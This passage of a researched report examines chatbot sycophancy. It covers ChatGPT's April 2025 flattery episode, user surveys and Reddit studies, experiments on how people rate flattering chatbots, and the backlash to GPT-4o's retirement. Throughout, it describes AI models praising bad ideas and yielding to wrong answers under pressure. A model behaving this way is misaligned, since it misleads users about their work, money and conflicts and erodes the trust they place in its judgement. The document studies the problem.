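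The boycott had several advantages that the critics of April 2025 lacked. It had an organizer, a moral cause and an obvious alternative in Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, had just turned down the same kind of work. Anthropic had also recently made it easier to import stored memories from another chatbot. And OpenAI could not end the dispute by restoring an earlier model, as it had done within days in April 2025. If the boycott cut weekly US use by about 2 percent with all those advantages, the flattery probably reduced it by less, although the two episodes differ too much for the comparison to give a reliable upper limit.

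### Where would the leavers have gone?

The boycott also suggests that departures from ChatGPT could be easier to detect in a small rival's audience figures than in ChatGPT's own. Lee estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. At that ratio, if one ChatGPT user in 60 moved to Claude, ChatGPT would lose less than 2 percent of its audience and Claude's would double.

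Claude's reputation on Reddit improved soon after the April update. Anthropic released Claude 4 on 22 May 2025, less than four weeks after Altman admitted that ChatGPT flattered too much. Over the next 55 days, the number of posts about Claude tripled and the negative share fell by 10.5 points, the most favorable shift that Rahimzadeh and colleagues found for any release. Anthropic's longer-term trend was also the opposite of OpenAI's. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the positive share of posts about Anthropic's models rose from about 20 to 35 percent, and the negative share fell from 49 to 27 percent.

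The content of the posts doesn't suggest that users were leaving ChatGPT because of its flattery, although the timing fits. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which became generally available with Claude 4. They read samples of posts on the topics that shrank and grew most. Claude Code appeared in 13 of 100 posts on the shrinking topics and 64 of 100 on the growing ones. The three fastest-growing topics all concerned programming or connecting Claude to other software.

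The weeks before Claude 4 are even harder to reconcile with a migration. The researchers' sample contains 1,609 posts about Claude from the 55 days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in late February, but only 1,058 from the 55 days before Claude 4, which include the whole flattery episode. Some decline was likely because new models always attract discussion, but a large influx of ChatGPT users looking for a franker chatbot should have offset it. People who wrote about Claude that spring often complained about declining performance, inconsistent behavior and the price of its new Max plan.

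Over the whole study, posts about Anthropic's models were negative more often in communities devoted to Claude (36.7 percent) than elsewhere (28.7 percent), so loyal fans alone don't explain the company's improved standing.

Posts about Google's Gemini more than doubled in the 104 days after Google released Gemini 2.5 in late March 2025, and the positive share rose by 3.7 percentage points. But that release came a month before ChatGPT's flattering update, and the period also includes Google's annual developer conference in May. People praised new tools for making videos and sharing their screens. Many also complained that Gemini had become worse or that Google had tightened its usage limits. Flattery isn't among the topics that grew or shrank most for either Gemini 2.5 or Claude 4.

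### Selling candor

OpenAI's rivals Google and Anthropic advertised lower sycophancy when they launched Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They evidently thought that some customers cared. But the new models also had other improvements, including better coding, so it is difficult to tell what persuaded anyone to switch.

Apptopia's figures give little sign that the claims brought in many consumers. Gemini's share of daily US users held steady at about 25 percent from December 2025 to March 2026. Claude's share was still under 2 percent in December, the month after Opus 4.5 came out. It reached about 4 percent in February and 10 percent in March, after the boycott began. Claude's number of daily users grew by 167 percent in March. The earlier growth could be partly due to Claude's manner, but the much larger jump in March followed a political dispute.

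Reddit posts don't isolate the effect of candor either. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and listed reduced sycophancy among its improvements. The share of negative posts about Claude fell by 7.7 points over the next 55 days. But it had risen by 6.4 points after Claude 4.1 in August, when Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits and a fault made one of its models perform worse for several days, so most of the later fall only reversed that rise. The share of positive posts about Gemini rose by 3.5 points after Gemini 3, but the study doesn't establish why.

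Customers who want a candid chatbot may find it hard to recognize one, and those who can't must rely on the seller's claims. A programmer can tell within an afternoon whether a coding tool has fixed a bug, but a person asking for an opinion on a business plan has no correct answer to compare with the chatbot's. Most of the students whom Bo and colleagues tested couldn't tell an agreeable assistant from a candid one.

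A promise of candor can also attract complaints. Elon Musk promoted xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as "maximally truth-seeking." Negative posts about Grok then rose by 8 points, and some quoted the slogan while complaining that Grok dodged questions or censored its answers. Musk's politics and the chatbot's technical problems also contributed to the criticism. Grok still gained users. Apptopia found that its share of daily US users rose from 8 percent in September 2025 to more than 15 percent in February 2026.

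## Do people turn against a flattering chatbot when they notice the flattery?

Experiments can isolate the effect of flattery in a way that ChatGPT's user totals can't, because researchers can give one group a flattering chatbot and a similar group a plainer one. The results depend heavily on how the plainer one behaves. People usually prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that criticizes them or stays impartial. But they tend to trust a chatbot less when it gushes as well as agrees, and making an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic doesn't seem to increase their approval of it. Warning people about the flattery lowers their trust only slightly.

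### Approval compared with blame

In March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University published *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in *Science*, reporting three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from a Reddit post, where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either endorsed the writer's behavior or sided with the Reddit users. In the other experiment, 800 participants talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their own lives.

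Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality. They also trusted the model more, by 6 to 8 percent for competence and 6 to 9 percent for integrity. When they rated how likely they were to bring it similar questions in future, the average rating was 13 percent higher. In the live chat, the difference was about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

Participants liked the sycophantic model even though it gave them worse guidance. After the live chat, they were about 25 percent more convinced that they had been in the right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those given non-sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those given sycophantic advice.

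The comparison may overstate how much people like flattery, because the non-sycophantic model disapproved of what the participant had done. Someone who described a quarrel with a sister got a chatbot that either took their side or found them at fault. They might have preferred the sycophantic one because they enjoyed its approval or because they disliked being blamed. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. That is a fair reason, but a developer can remove flattery from a product without replacing it with blame. The 13 percent figure therefore doesn't show how much goodwill a company would lose by making its chatbot tactful and candid.

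The experiments also provide little evidence about flattery that people notice. Participants called the sycophantic model objective about as often as they did the other model, so many of them probably took its agreement for an honest judgment.

### Adding a neutral chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three versions of GPT-4o. One version affirmed the user's views, one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and one challenged the user's reasoning. Participants saw the versions in random order, labelled only as Models A, B and C, and then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to.

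People chose the sycophantic version 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and those who picked the challenging version were more likely to call its advice the most objective.

This result is harder to dismiss as a dislike of blame. Participants had also just tried two alternatives, so they had a better chance than most users to notice that one chatbot agreed with everything, and a majority still preferred it. But the neutral version was probably plainer than any popular chatbot. GPT-4o tends to agree even without instructions, so the researchers used a second AI step to remove validating language from its replies. The sycophantic version had the same instructions about tone as the others.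 It supported people's views, but the researchers hadn't told it to shower them with compliments as ChatGPT did in April 2025.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on Kelsey Piper's guess that users come to hate flattery when every answer contains it. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Throughout, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and found their conversations more helpful than the other groups did. Their sense of being understood also grew faster than the neutral group's.

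Piper's guess was therefore wrong for this kind of steady, moderate agreement, at least over three weeks. However, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

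### Adding an ordinary chatbot

OpenAI was choosing between two versions of an already agreeable assistant, not between flattery and strict neutrality, so the most relevant experiments include a chatbot that behaves as it usually does.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain of Duke University gave GPT-5.4 mini four styles: one that put accuracy before agreement, the model's ordinary style, and two degrees of sycophancy. Each of 200 people then talked with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In a separate automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer.

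| Style | Correct answers after pressure | Respect rating compared with accuracy-first style | Satisfaction rating compared with accuracy-first style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Baseline | Baseline |
| Ordinary manner | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated each version on five-point scales. They liked the accuracy-first version least, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary model for respect, satisfaction or trust, and the strongly sycophantic one lost most of its accuracy under pressure.

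One reason may be that the ordinary model was already agreeable. On three standard tests, it matched the user's stated opinion between 72 and 80 percent of the time, while a model that ignored that opinion would have matched it about half the time. The researchers also caution that their instructions changed the chatbot's manner along with its willingness to disagree. Participants may have objected to how the accuracy-first version corrected them. If so, a more tactful version could be both accurate and popular.

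In a larger experiment, people liked the more sycophantic version of an AI less. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to divide savings between a safe account and a stock fund. After saying which way they were leaning, participants made some of the decisions alone and others after chatting with an AI for a few minutes. In some chats, the AI imitated ChatGPT's usual manner. In others, it had an added instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

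The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62 percent of the arguments it raised supported whatever the participant was inclined to do. With the added instruction, the share was 77 percent. Participants didn't know about the instruction, but they rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less likely to ask for the same chatbot in a later conversation, though this was statistically the weakest of the three results, significant only at the 10 percent level. The researchers honored the request for a random 1 percent of participants, which gave people a small reason to answer sincerely.

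Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model on the market, and their more sycophantic one was well above that average. They suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as users want.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Moving from criticism or strict neutrality to support makes a chatbot more popular, while moving from support to heavy flattery has little effect on its popularity or reduces it. The kind of conversation also matters. Ibrahim and colleagues had people talk about their personal lives, where feeling understood is part of what they came for. Most of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study had money at stake, and some had a correct answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that how much human raters favor agreement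 depends on the subject and on how open the user seems to be to correction. In many pairs of answers, the preferred and rejected ones were equally validating.

### When support becomes too much

Yu and Rau (2026), two researchers at Tsinghua University, looked for the point at which support stops helping. For *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, they used Google's Gemini to help write replies to accounts of conflicts at five levels of validation: critical, neutral, politely supportive, strongly approving, and effusive and deferential. They collected 501 usable questionnaires about personal conflicts and 502 about conflicts at work. To measure whether people noticed the sycophancy, they asked participants how much they agreed with statements such as "This AI assistant is just telling me what I wanted to hear."

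People noticed the flattery, rating replies as more sycophantic as the level of validation rose, with an especially large increase between polite support and strong approval. They trusted the chatbot more and thought it more competent when its replies were neutral or politely supportive than when they were critical, but both ratings fell once the replies became strongly approving or effusive. The fall was clearest for conflicts at work. People were more forgiving when the replies concerned personal relationships, and even rated the most effusive replies as warmer than the merely approving ones.

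Of all these experiments, this one gives the most direct evidence that people trust a chatbot less when they recognize its flattery. But participants read a series of prepared replies instead of having conversations, which may have made the extravagant replies stand out more than they would in daily use.

Agreeing with users can raise or lower their trust, depending on whether the chatbot also compliments them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and either moved toward the user's opinion or kept a balanced view. Moving toward the user's opinion made a neutral chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust in it, but made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust.

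The compliments also raised trust in one way, by making the chatbot feel more like a social companion. Sun and Wang suggest that people take a single friendly signal at face value but wonder about the chatbot's motives when they see several at once. The *Science* experiments found weak evidence of the same pattern. Agreement raised people's trust in the model's integrity by 0.61 points, but a warm, human-like style reduced that gain by 0.57 points. The reduction was barely statistically significant, and style made no such difference to ratings of quality or willingness to return.

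The April update combined extravagant praise with ready agreement, the mixture that did worst in Sun and Wang's experiment. This may explain why so many people found it insincere. The experiment also suggests that a developer could repair its reputation by removing the compliments but keeping the agreement, which could lead people to trust the chatbot more without better reason.

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), an early study, also found that sycophancy lowers trust. Participants used either a standard language model or a sycophantic version, then decided whether to continue with it. Those who used the sycophantic version said they trusted it less than the other group trusted the standard model, and their decisions also showed less trust. Participants could check the accuracy of the model's answers, which may have helped them notice when it agreed with mistakes.

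Being able to check a chatbot's advice doesn't always turn people against a flattering one. The students Bo and colleagues tested could see how well their programs were performing, yet they rated the chatbot that endorsed their mistakes as highly as the one that corrected them. They were beginners, and the two programs they repaired had different faults, so a student who got a poor result could easily have blamed the problem or their own inexperience instead of the advice.

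### What a warning changes

Unlike the earlier experiments, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues' *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) changed only what people knew about the sycophancy. The 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with the same sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and only the banner above the chat varied. One group saw no banner, and another saw only a notice that the chatbot was an AI. A third group was warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth group saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

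The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. Both warnings about sycophancy made people see the chatbot as less objective, trust it less and feel less inclined to return to it, but the changes were small. The shorter warning lowered people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.15 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw no banner would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the warning about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the warning had no effect.

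The two studies used nearly the same procedure, so the effect of the warnings can be roughly compared with the effect of flattery in the live chat in *Science*. The published figures from the live chat imply that sycophancy raised people's intention to return by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with the disapproving model. The two warnings lowered it by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. By this comparison, the warnings removed between a third and a half of the extra willingness to return.

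The warnings protected people even less. Participants who saw a warning were about as convinced they were in the right as those who didn't, and no more willing to make amends. They also felt just as understood, validated and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues think a warning may change people's considered opinion of the chatbot but not the feelings through which it influences them.

Du and colleagues cite studies of older computer programs with similar results. People felt better and rated a program higher when it flattered them, even if they recognized that the praise was insincere or inaccurate.

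A banner warning that a chatbot may be sycophantic is a weak substitute for seeing the flattery firsthand, though, because people readily accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. A user who proposes a soggy cereal cafe and gets encouragement will probably react more strongly than someone who has only read a general warning.

Du and colleagues point out that when one person flatters another, onlookers can often see it and may ridicule it, whereas a chatbot usually flatters its user in private. In April, screenshots made ChatGPT's flattery public. Someone who might have skimmed past a compliment in their own chat saw thousands of people laughing at a similar one and learned that ChatGPT was saying much the same to everybody, which made the praise worth much less. None of these experiments tested the effect of public ridicule, so they may understate how strongly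 people turn against flattery once it has been widely mocked.

On this evidence, noticing that a chatbot agrees with them doesn't usually turn people against it. They are more likely to object when the praise is extravagant or comes with suspiciously quick agreement, or when they need sound judgment about work or money. Someone who wants comfort after an argument may recognize the validation and still be glad of it.

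### What users do after catching it

Noshin and colleagues searched the largest ChatGPT community on Reddit for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users caught ChatGPT being sycophantic by submitting deliberately bad ideas, pretending to be someone else, or asking the same question in different ways to see whether its answer changed to match their wording. Others put the same request to Claude or Gemini, or checked the answer against a search engine or a book.

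Many then tried to fix the problem themselves. About 8 percent of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. One user recommended hiding the answer they hoped for. They explained that if someone felt unwell and asked whether bananas could be an allergen, ChatGPT would warn them off bananas, so it was better to ask about the fruit's benefits and drawbacks. Another found that personality instructions beginning with "Be" made ChatGPT more robotic than ones beginning with "You are." Someone else had learned to skip the opening compliments.

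Some users went further. The study attributes several of its examples to one user, who relied on ChatGPT for a startup. After catching it approving weak business ideas, this user set it up to challenge faulty reasoning. The user reported that ChatGPT now pushed back, but also reported switching to Grok, which had called an offensive joke rude. Another person stopped talking to AI about personal matters. A third had believed in a project because ChatGPT encouraged it, then lost all motivation when they realized that the encouragement meant nothing.

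OpenAI is better off when users write custom instructions than when they switch to Grok, because users who customize ChatGPT are planning to keep using it. The work may even make leaving harder, since they would have to make the same adjustments to a new chatbot. Noshin and colleagues don't report how many people switched, so their study can't show which response was more common.

Many users welcomed the validation. The researchers estimated that about 10 percent of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or similar behavior and 9.5 percent was negative. A self-described mental wellness practitioner praised GPT-4o for telling struggling people that seeking help took courage. Others compared its manner to the "unconditional positive regard" that the psychologist Carl Rogers thought essential to therapy. Some said it had helped them recognize abuse or get through a crisis.

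The near tie between praise and complaint is only a rough guide. The researchers counted emotional words with an automated list, which can't reliably distinguish happiness about the flattery from happiness about something else. Their search also picked out people already discussing the subject, and it covered the months when many users were mourning GPT-4o, which OpenAI had withdrawn in August.

Explicit loss of trust was less common, at about 1.3 percent of the discussion. One user complained that ChatGPT told them they were correct whenever they pushed back, and added that they weren't always correct. This complaint is more serious than irritation at stock compliments, which a person can skip. If the chatbot agrees with whatever people say, they can't rely on its agreement even when they are right.

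Many users also believed that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering on purpose to keep them engaged. One cited the old instruction to match the user's "vibe" as proof, months after OpenAI had confirmed that this line did not cause the April problem. If Sun and Wang are right that flattery becomes less appealing once people suspect a motive, this belief could do more lasting damage than the compliments themselves. The suspicion would also apply to OpenAI itself, so it could outlast any particular model.

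### From a good rating to a loyal customer

Most of these experiments end by asking people how they feel after a few minutes with a chatbot, which is a poor measure of brand loyalty. The chatbots had no brand name, price or record of the user's past conversations, and the participants were paid for their time. Saying you would probably bring a similar question back to "Model B" is also weaker evidence of loyalty than paying $20 a month for it.

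The advantage of flattery tended to be smaller when researchers recorded what people did. In the Duke study, people disliked the accuracy-first chatbot but exchanged about as many messages with it as with the strongly sycophantic one. In the three-week study, about one in six people with a chatbot didn't complete all the sessions, and those with the challenging or neutral version were not significantly more likely to drop out. A $10 bonus for finishing would have kept some participants going.

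OpenAI's trial is the main exception, since people who received the April update reportedly returned to ChatGPT more often each day. It is the only one of these tests in which people used a real product as they normally would. But it ended before the public mockery began, so it measured how users respond to flattery before anyone has pointed it out to them.

A company may also misjudge from these experiments which customers it is pleasing. The same person can want sympathy about a breakup and a frank opinion of a sales forecast, and an average rating hides that difference. People in Yu and Rau's study were quickest to lose trust in a flattering chatbot when the subject was work, and business customers bring in a large share of OpenAI's revenue. A chatbot that gains daily visits by comforting free users could therefore lose standing with some of the customers who pay the most.

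## What happened when OpenAI took GPT-4o away?

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less agreeable model, and set off a protest that lasted months longer than the anger over the April update. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within five days and then spent the autumn making its newer models warmer. The protest isn't clear evidence that users punish candor more than flattery, because OpenAI had also taken away their choice of model, changed how well ChatGPT worked and disrupted projects that users had built around GPT-4o.

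### A launch and a quick reversal

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described the model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained it not to agree too much, using examples that would normally lead a model to do so. The company acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied, but said GPT-5 had improved in other ways. Users could also choose from four preset personalities, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd.

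ChatGPT users could no longer choose GPT-4o. OpenAI removed eight older models at once because it wanted to replace ChatGPT's confusing menu of models with software that picked one for each question. Users got no notice period, as Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. If they reopened an old conversation with GPT-4o, GPT-5 continued it.

On Friday Altman wrote, in a post that Willison quoted, that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" because the "autoswitcher" had been broken for much of the previous day. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) describes complaints about shorter answers, slower responses and tighter usage limits, even for subscribers. Some users suspected that OpenAI was saving money.

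Altman and his colleagues took questions on Reddit that Friday, and the loss of GPT-4o dominated the session. According to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*, one user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." Around noon in California, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to watch how many people used it. By Tuesday, 12 August, GPT-4o was in the menu for all paying users, though not for free users, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

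Thurrott reported in *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* that Altman admitted OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities. Altman also said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on for their work. Ticong (2025) mentioned subscription cancellations in a TechRepublic headline, but OpenAI did not publish a count.

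### What the protesters missed

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts published on X with the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and found attachment to GPT-4o in about 27 percent and reliance on it for work in about 13 percent. These figures overlap, because 6 percent of posts expressed both.

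People who relied on GPT-4o for work had learned its quirks and built routines around its answers. One person who used it to run a creative business called its sudden removal a huge blow. Others found GPT-5 less creative or unpleasant. One user, who wrote that "a lot of smart people are assholes," didn't care that the new model was smarter.

People attached to GPT-4o wrote about losing a friend. One had a companion called Rui and insisted that "he's not Rui" without the old model. Another regretted not being able to say goodbye.

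Losing the choice angered people for both reasons. About 52 percent of posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced" also talked about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of posts that mentioned lost choice mildly or not at all. However, only 31 posts used such words, and complaining of being forced is already close to talking about rights. The same posts were no more likely than others to express grief, so lost choice seems to have been a grievance separate from grief.

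The 1,482 hashtag posts came from 381 accounts, and anyone using the hashtag probably wanted GPT-4o back. For *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) searched more broadly for mentions of the model and analyzed 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, most on X. Attachment was the main subject of 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. English speakers were more likely to joke, insult someone or criticize the company. Only six of the 150 posts were mainly about performance.

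Naito suggests that people in Japan tend to define themselves more through relationships. The sample isn't enough to test that explanation, because Japanese and English speakers may use X differently. Naito also checked the classifications against ones made by a version of GPT-5, the model many posters were complaining about. Still, the large difference suggests that a company could lose more goodwill in some countries than in others by replacing a chatbot's personality.

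The largest study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covers 61,846 #keep4o posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, dated August 2025 to March 2026. An AI model sorted the posts by subject, reasons for keeping GPT-4o, and demands.

| Reason given for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its manner or the quality of its answers | 31% |
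| Users' rights or fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support or a shared history of work | 11% |

A single post could count toward two reasons. A human researcher has checked only the reasons assigned to a sample of 200 posts, so the percentages are provisional. No category covers only people who wanted GPT-4o to agree with them. Someone who wrote that GPT-4o understood them, for example, might have valued its grasp of a complicated situation or its tendency to take their side.

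The protest also damaged trust in OpenAI. In 46 percent of the posts that made a demand, people wanted the company to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. In 42 percent, they asked it to keep or restore GPT-4o.

OpenAI gave the protesters more reasons to resent it. At the GPT-5 launch, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In late September, Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. In November, an OpenAI technical staff member who posts as roon wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon."

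Only 2.3 percent of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai also found that few people described moving to another service, and suggests that many thought their companion could exist only on OpenAI's system. If so, their attachment gave them a reason to remain customers while they protested, and OpenAI risked removing that reason if it retired the model.

### "Code Orange"

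In mid-August, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because users had complained that it was too formal. ChatGPT would add small remarks such as "Good question" or "Great start." The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported that Altman also promised users more control over the model's style.

Other customers disliked the change. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported a backlash against the friendlier version. On OpenAI's forum, a developer who was about to put GPT-5 into a product complained in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* that "Great question!" had started appearing. OpenAI couldn't satisfy both groups with one default personality, a problem it had acknowledged after the April update.

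In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message telling employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to the goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to the reporters.

The Code Orange is the best evidence that a less agreeable chatbot carried a commercial cost, because the head of the product made the connection himself and had internal usage data. But the reported message includes no figures and doesn't separate the effects of GPT-5's candor from those of its tone or its new safety measures. The target also suggests that OpenAI was worried about slower growth, not that it was losing customers. Weekly users had increased by 14 percent in the nine weeks to early October, yet OpenAI was aiming for only 5 percent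 more daily users in a slightly longer period.

Altman announced in mid-October that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. The company planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, which it had once barred developers from offering. It also gave users more personalities to choose from and released GPT-5.1 in November. OpenAI later wrote that feedback from paying users who preferred GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and its successor, GPT-5.2. Reddit posts about OpenAI's models turned sharply more negative after GPT-5, then became somewhat less negative after GPT-5.1.

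OpenAI kept changing ChatGPT's tone. It made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational on 22 January 2026, then made its answers more "measured and grounded" on 10 February. In March it introduced GPT-5.3 Instant, which used fewer unnecessary caveats.

### A warm answer can be frank

Warmth is how kindly a chatbot treats the user, and unlike sycophancy, it doesn't have to make the chatbot less candid. If someone shares a short story with a weak ending, a warm, candid chatbot might say that the sisters' quarrel is moving but the last page explains too much, and offer to help revise it. A sycophantic one would call the ending perfect, though it might do so without any warmth.

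OpenAI relied on this distinction in August, when it said its tests had found no increase in sycophancy after it made GPT-5 friendlier. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that the company hadn't explained how praising what users typed differed from flattering them. The objection is reasonable, because "Good question" is an honest judgment only if the chatbot doesn't say it in response to bad ones. Saying it regardless of what the user asks is the kind of stock praise that people noticed in April. But reassuring someone who is upset needn't involve false praise.

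In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the protesters' claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They wrote the user's side of 14 emotional conversations and ran each one five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the smallest GPT-5 model. An AI judge scored 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six measures. The table compares the oldest and newest of the three models.

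| Measure (higher is better) | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was not statistically significant, but the other two were. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman conclude that people had mistaken a change in safety for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o's less consistent answers included some unusually moving ones, which users remembered.

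That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The researchers told every model to "be warm," which could have removed the difference users had noticed. All three scored close to the maximum for empathy, leaving little room to tell them apart. The judge was a product of Keeman's company, and no human experts checked its scores. The researchers used the models through the API, where the latest fixed version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024. If they used a fixed version, it was older than the GPT-4o that people mourned.

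The experiment still supports the narrower claim that a newer model can answer as empathetically as GPT-4o when a developer asks it to, at least as judged by another AI. It didn't measure sycophancy, so it can't show whether GPT-5 was equally warm while agreeing less. But it gives no reason to think that a developer must make a chatbot cold to make it safer.

### How many people were still choosing GPT-4o?

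On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Altman had promised users "plenty" of notice, but they got 15 days. OpenAI said it was retiring the model because its newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

OpenAI didn't say what total the 0.1 percent was based on. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. The 100 million figure looks low, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that hundreds of millions of people a day were using ChatGPT's default model as early as spring 2025. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT-4o on February 13* (2026) put weekly users at more than 800 million. The middle row below illustrates "hundreds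 of millions."

| Total used for the 0.1 percent | People choosing GPT-4o | Yearly revenue at $20 a month each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million daily users | 100,000 | $24 million |
| 300 million daily users | 300,000 | $72 million |
| 800 million weekly users | 800,000 | $192 million |

The share describes people choosing a model "each day," so it most naturally applies to daily users, which makes a few hundred thousand the most plausible answer. Even if all 800,000 people in the last row had canceled, OpenAI would have lost about 1 percent of the $20 billion annualized revenue that Sacra estimated for 2025.

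The percentage also makes GPT-4o look less popular than it was among people who could use it, because most ChatGPT users didn't pay and had been unable to select it since August. If subscribers made up one in 18 daily users, as they did of weekly users in early 2026, GPT-4o's users would be about 1.8 percent of subscribers. Subscribers probably visited more often than free users, which would make that share lower.

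The percentage also doesn't measure how many people had minded the change in August. By January some would have left, and others would have grown used to GPT-5 or been satisfied with GPT-5.1. Those who remained had to pick GPT-4o from a menu, and ChatGPT could still switch their emotional conversations to another model. One X user called the official figure "hilariously pathetic."

The users who remained were devoted to GPT-4o. Posts with the #keep4o hashtag peaked around the retirement, surpassing their high from the previous August. During Altman's live podcast appearance on 6 February, the host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Some users tried to build their own versions through the API. On 17 February, OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version closest to the one they had used in ChatGPT.

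Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of these users canceled. The boycott over OpenAI's military contract began 15 days after the retirement, so any later cancellations would be hard to separate from that much larger protest. OpenAI became more careful about giving notice. In May 2026, it gave users 30 days' warning before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days' before retiring o3.

### Did users punish candor?

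Some observers thought the backlash proved how much people wanted to be flattered. In *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant compared OpenAI to a cigarette company that had tried to cut off its addicts and then given in. Another blamed the launch, which had left users with "reduced limits and stupider models," but agreed that OpenAI had reduced sycophancy and received a flood of complaints. That participant thought the company could conclude either that sycophancy was terrifying or that a model's popularity depended on it.

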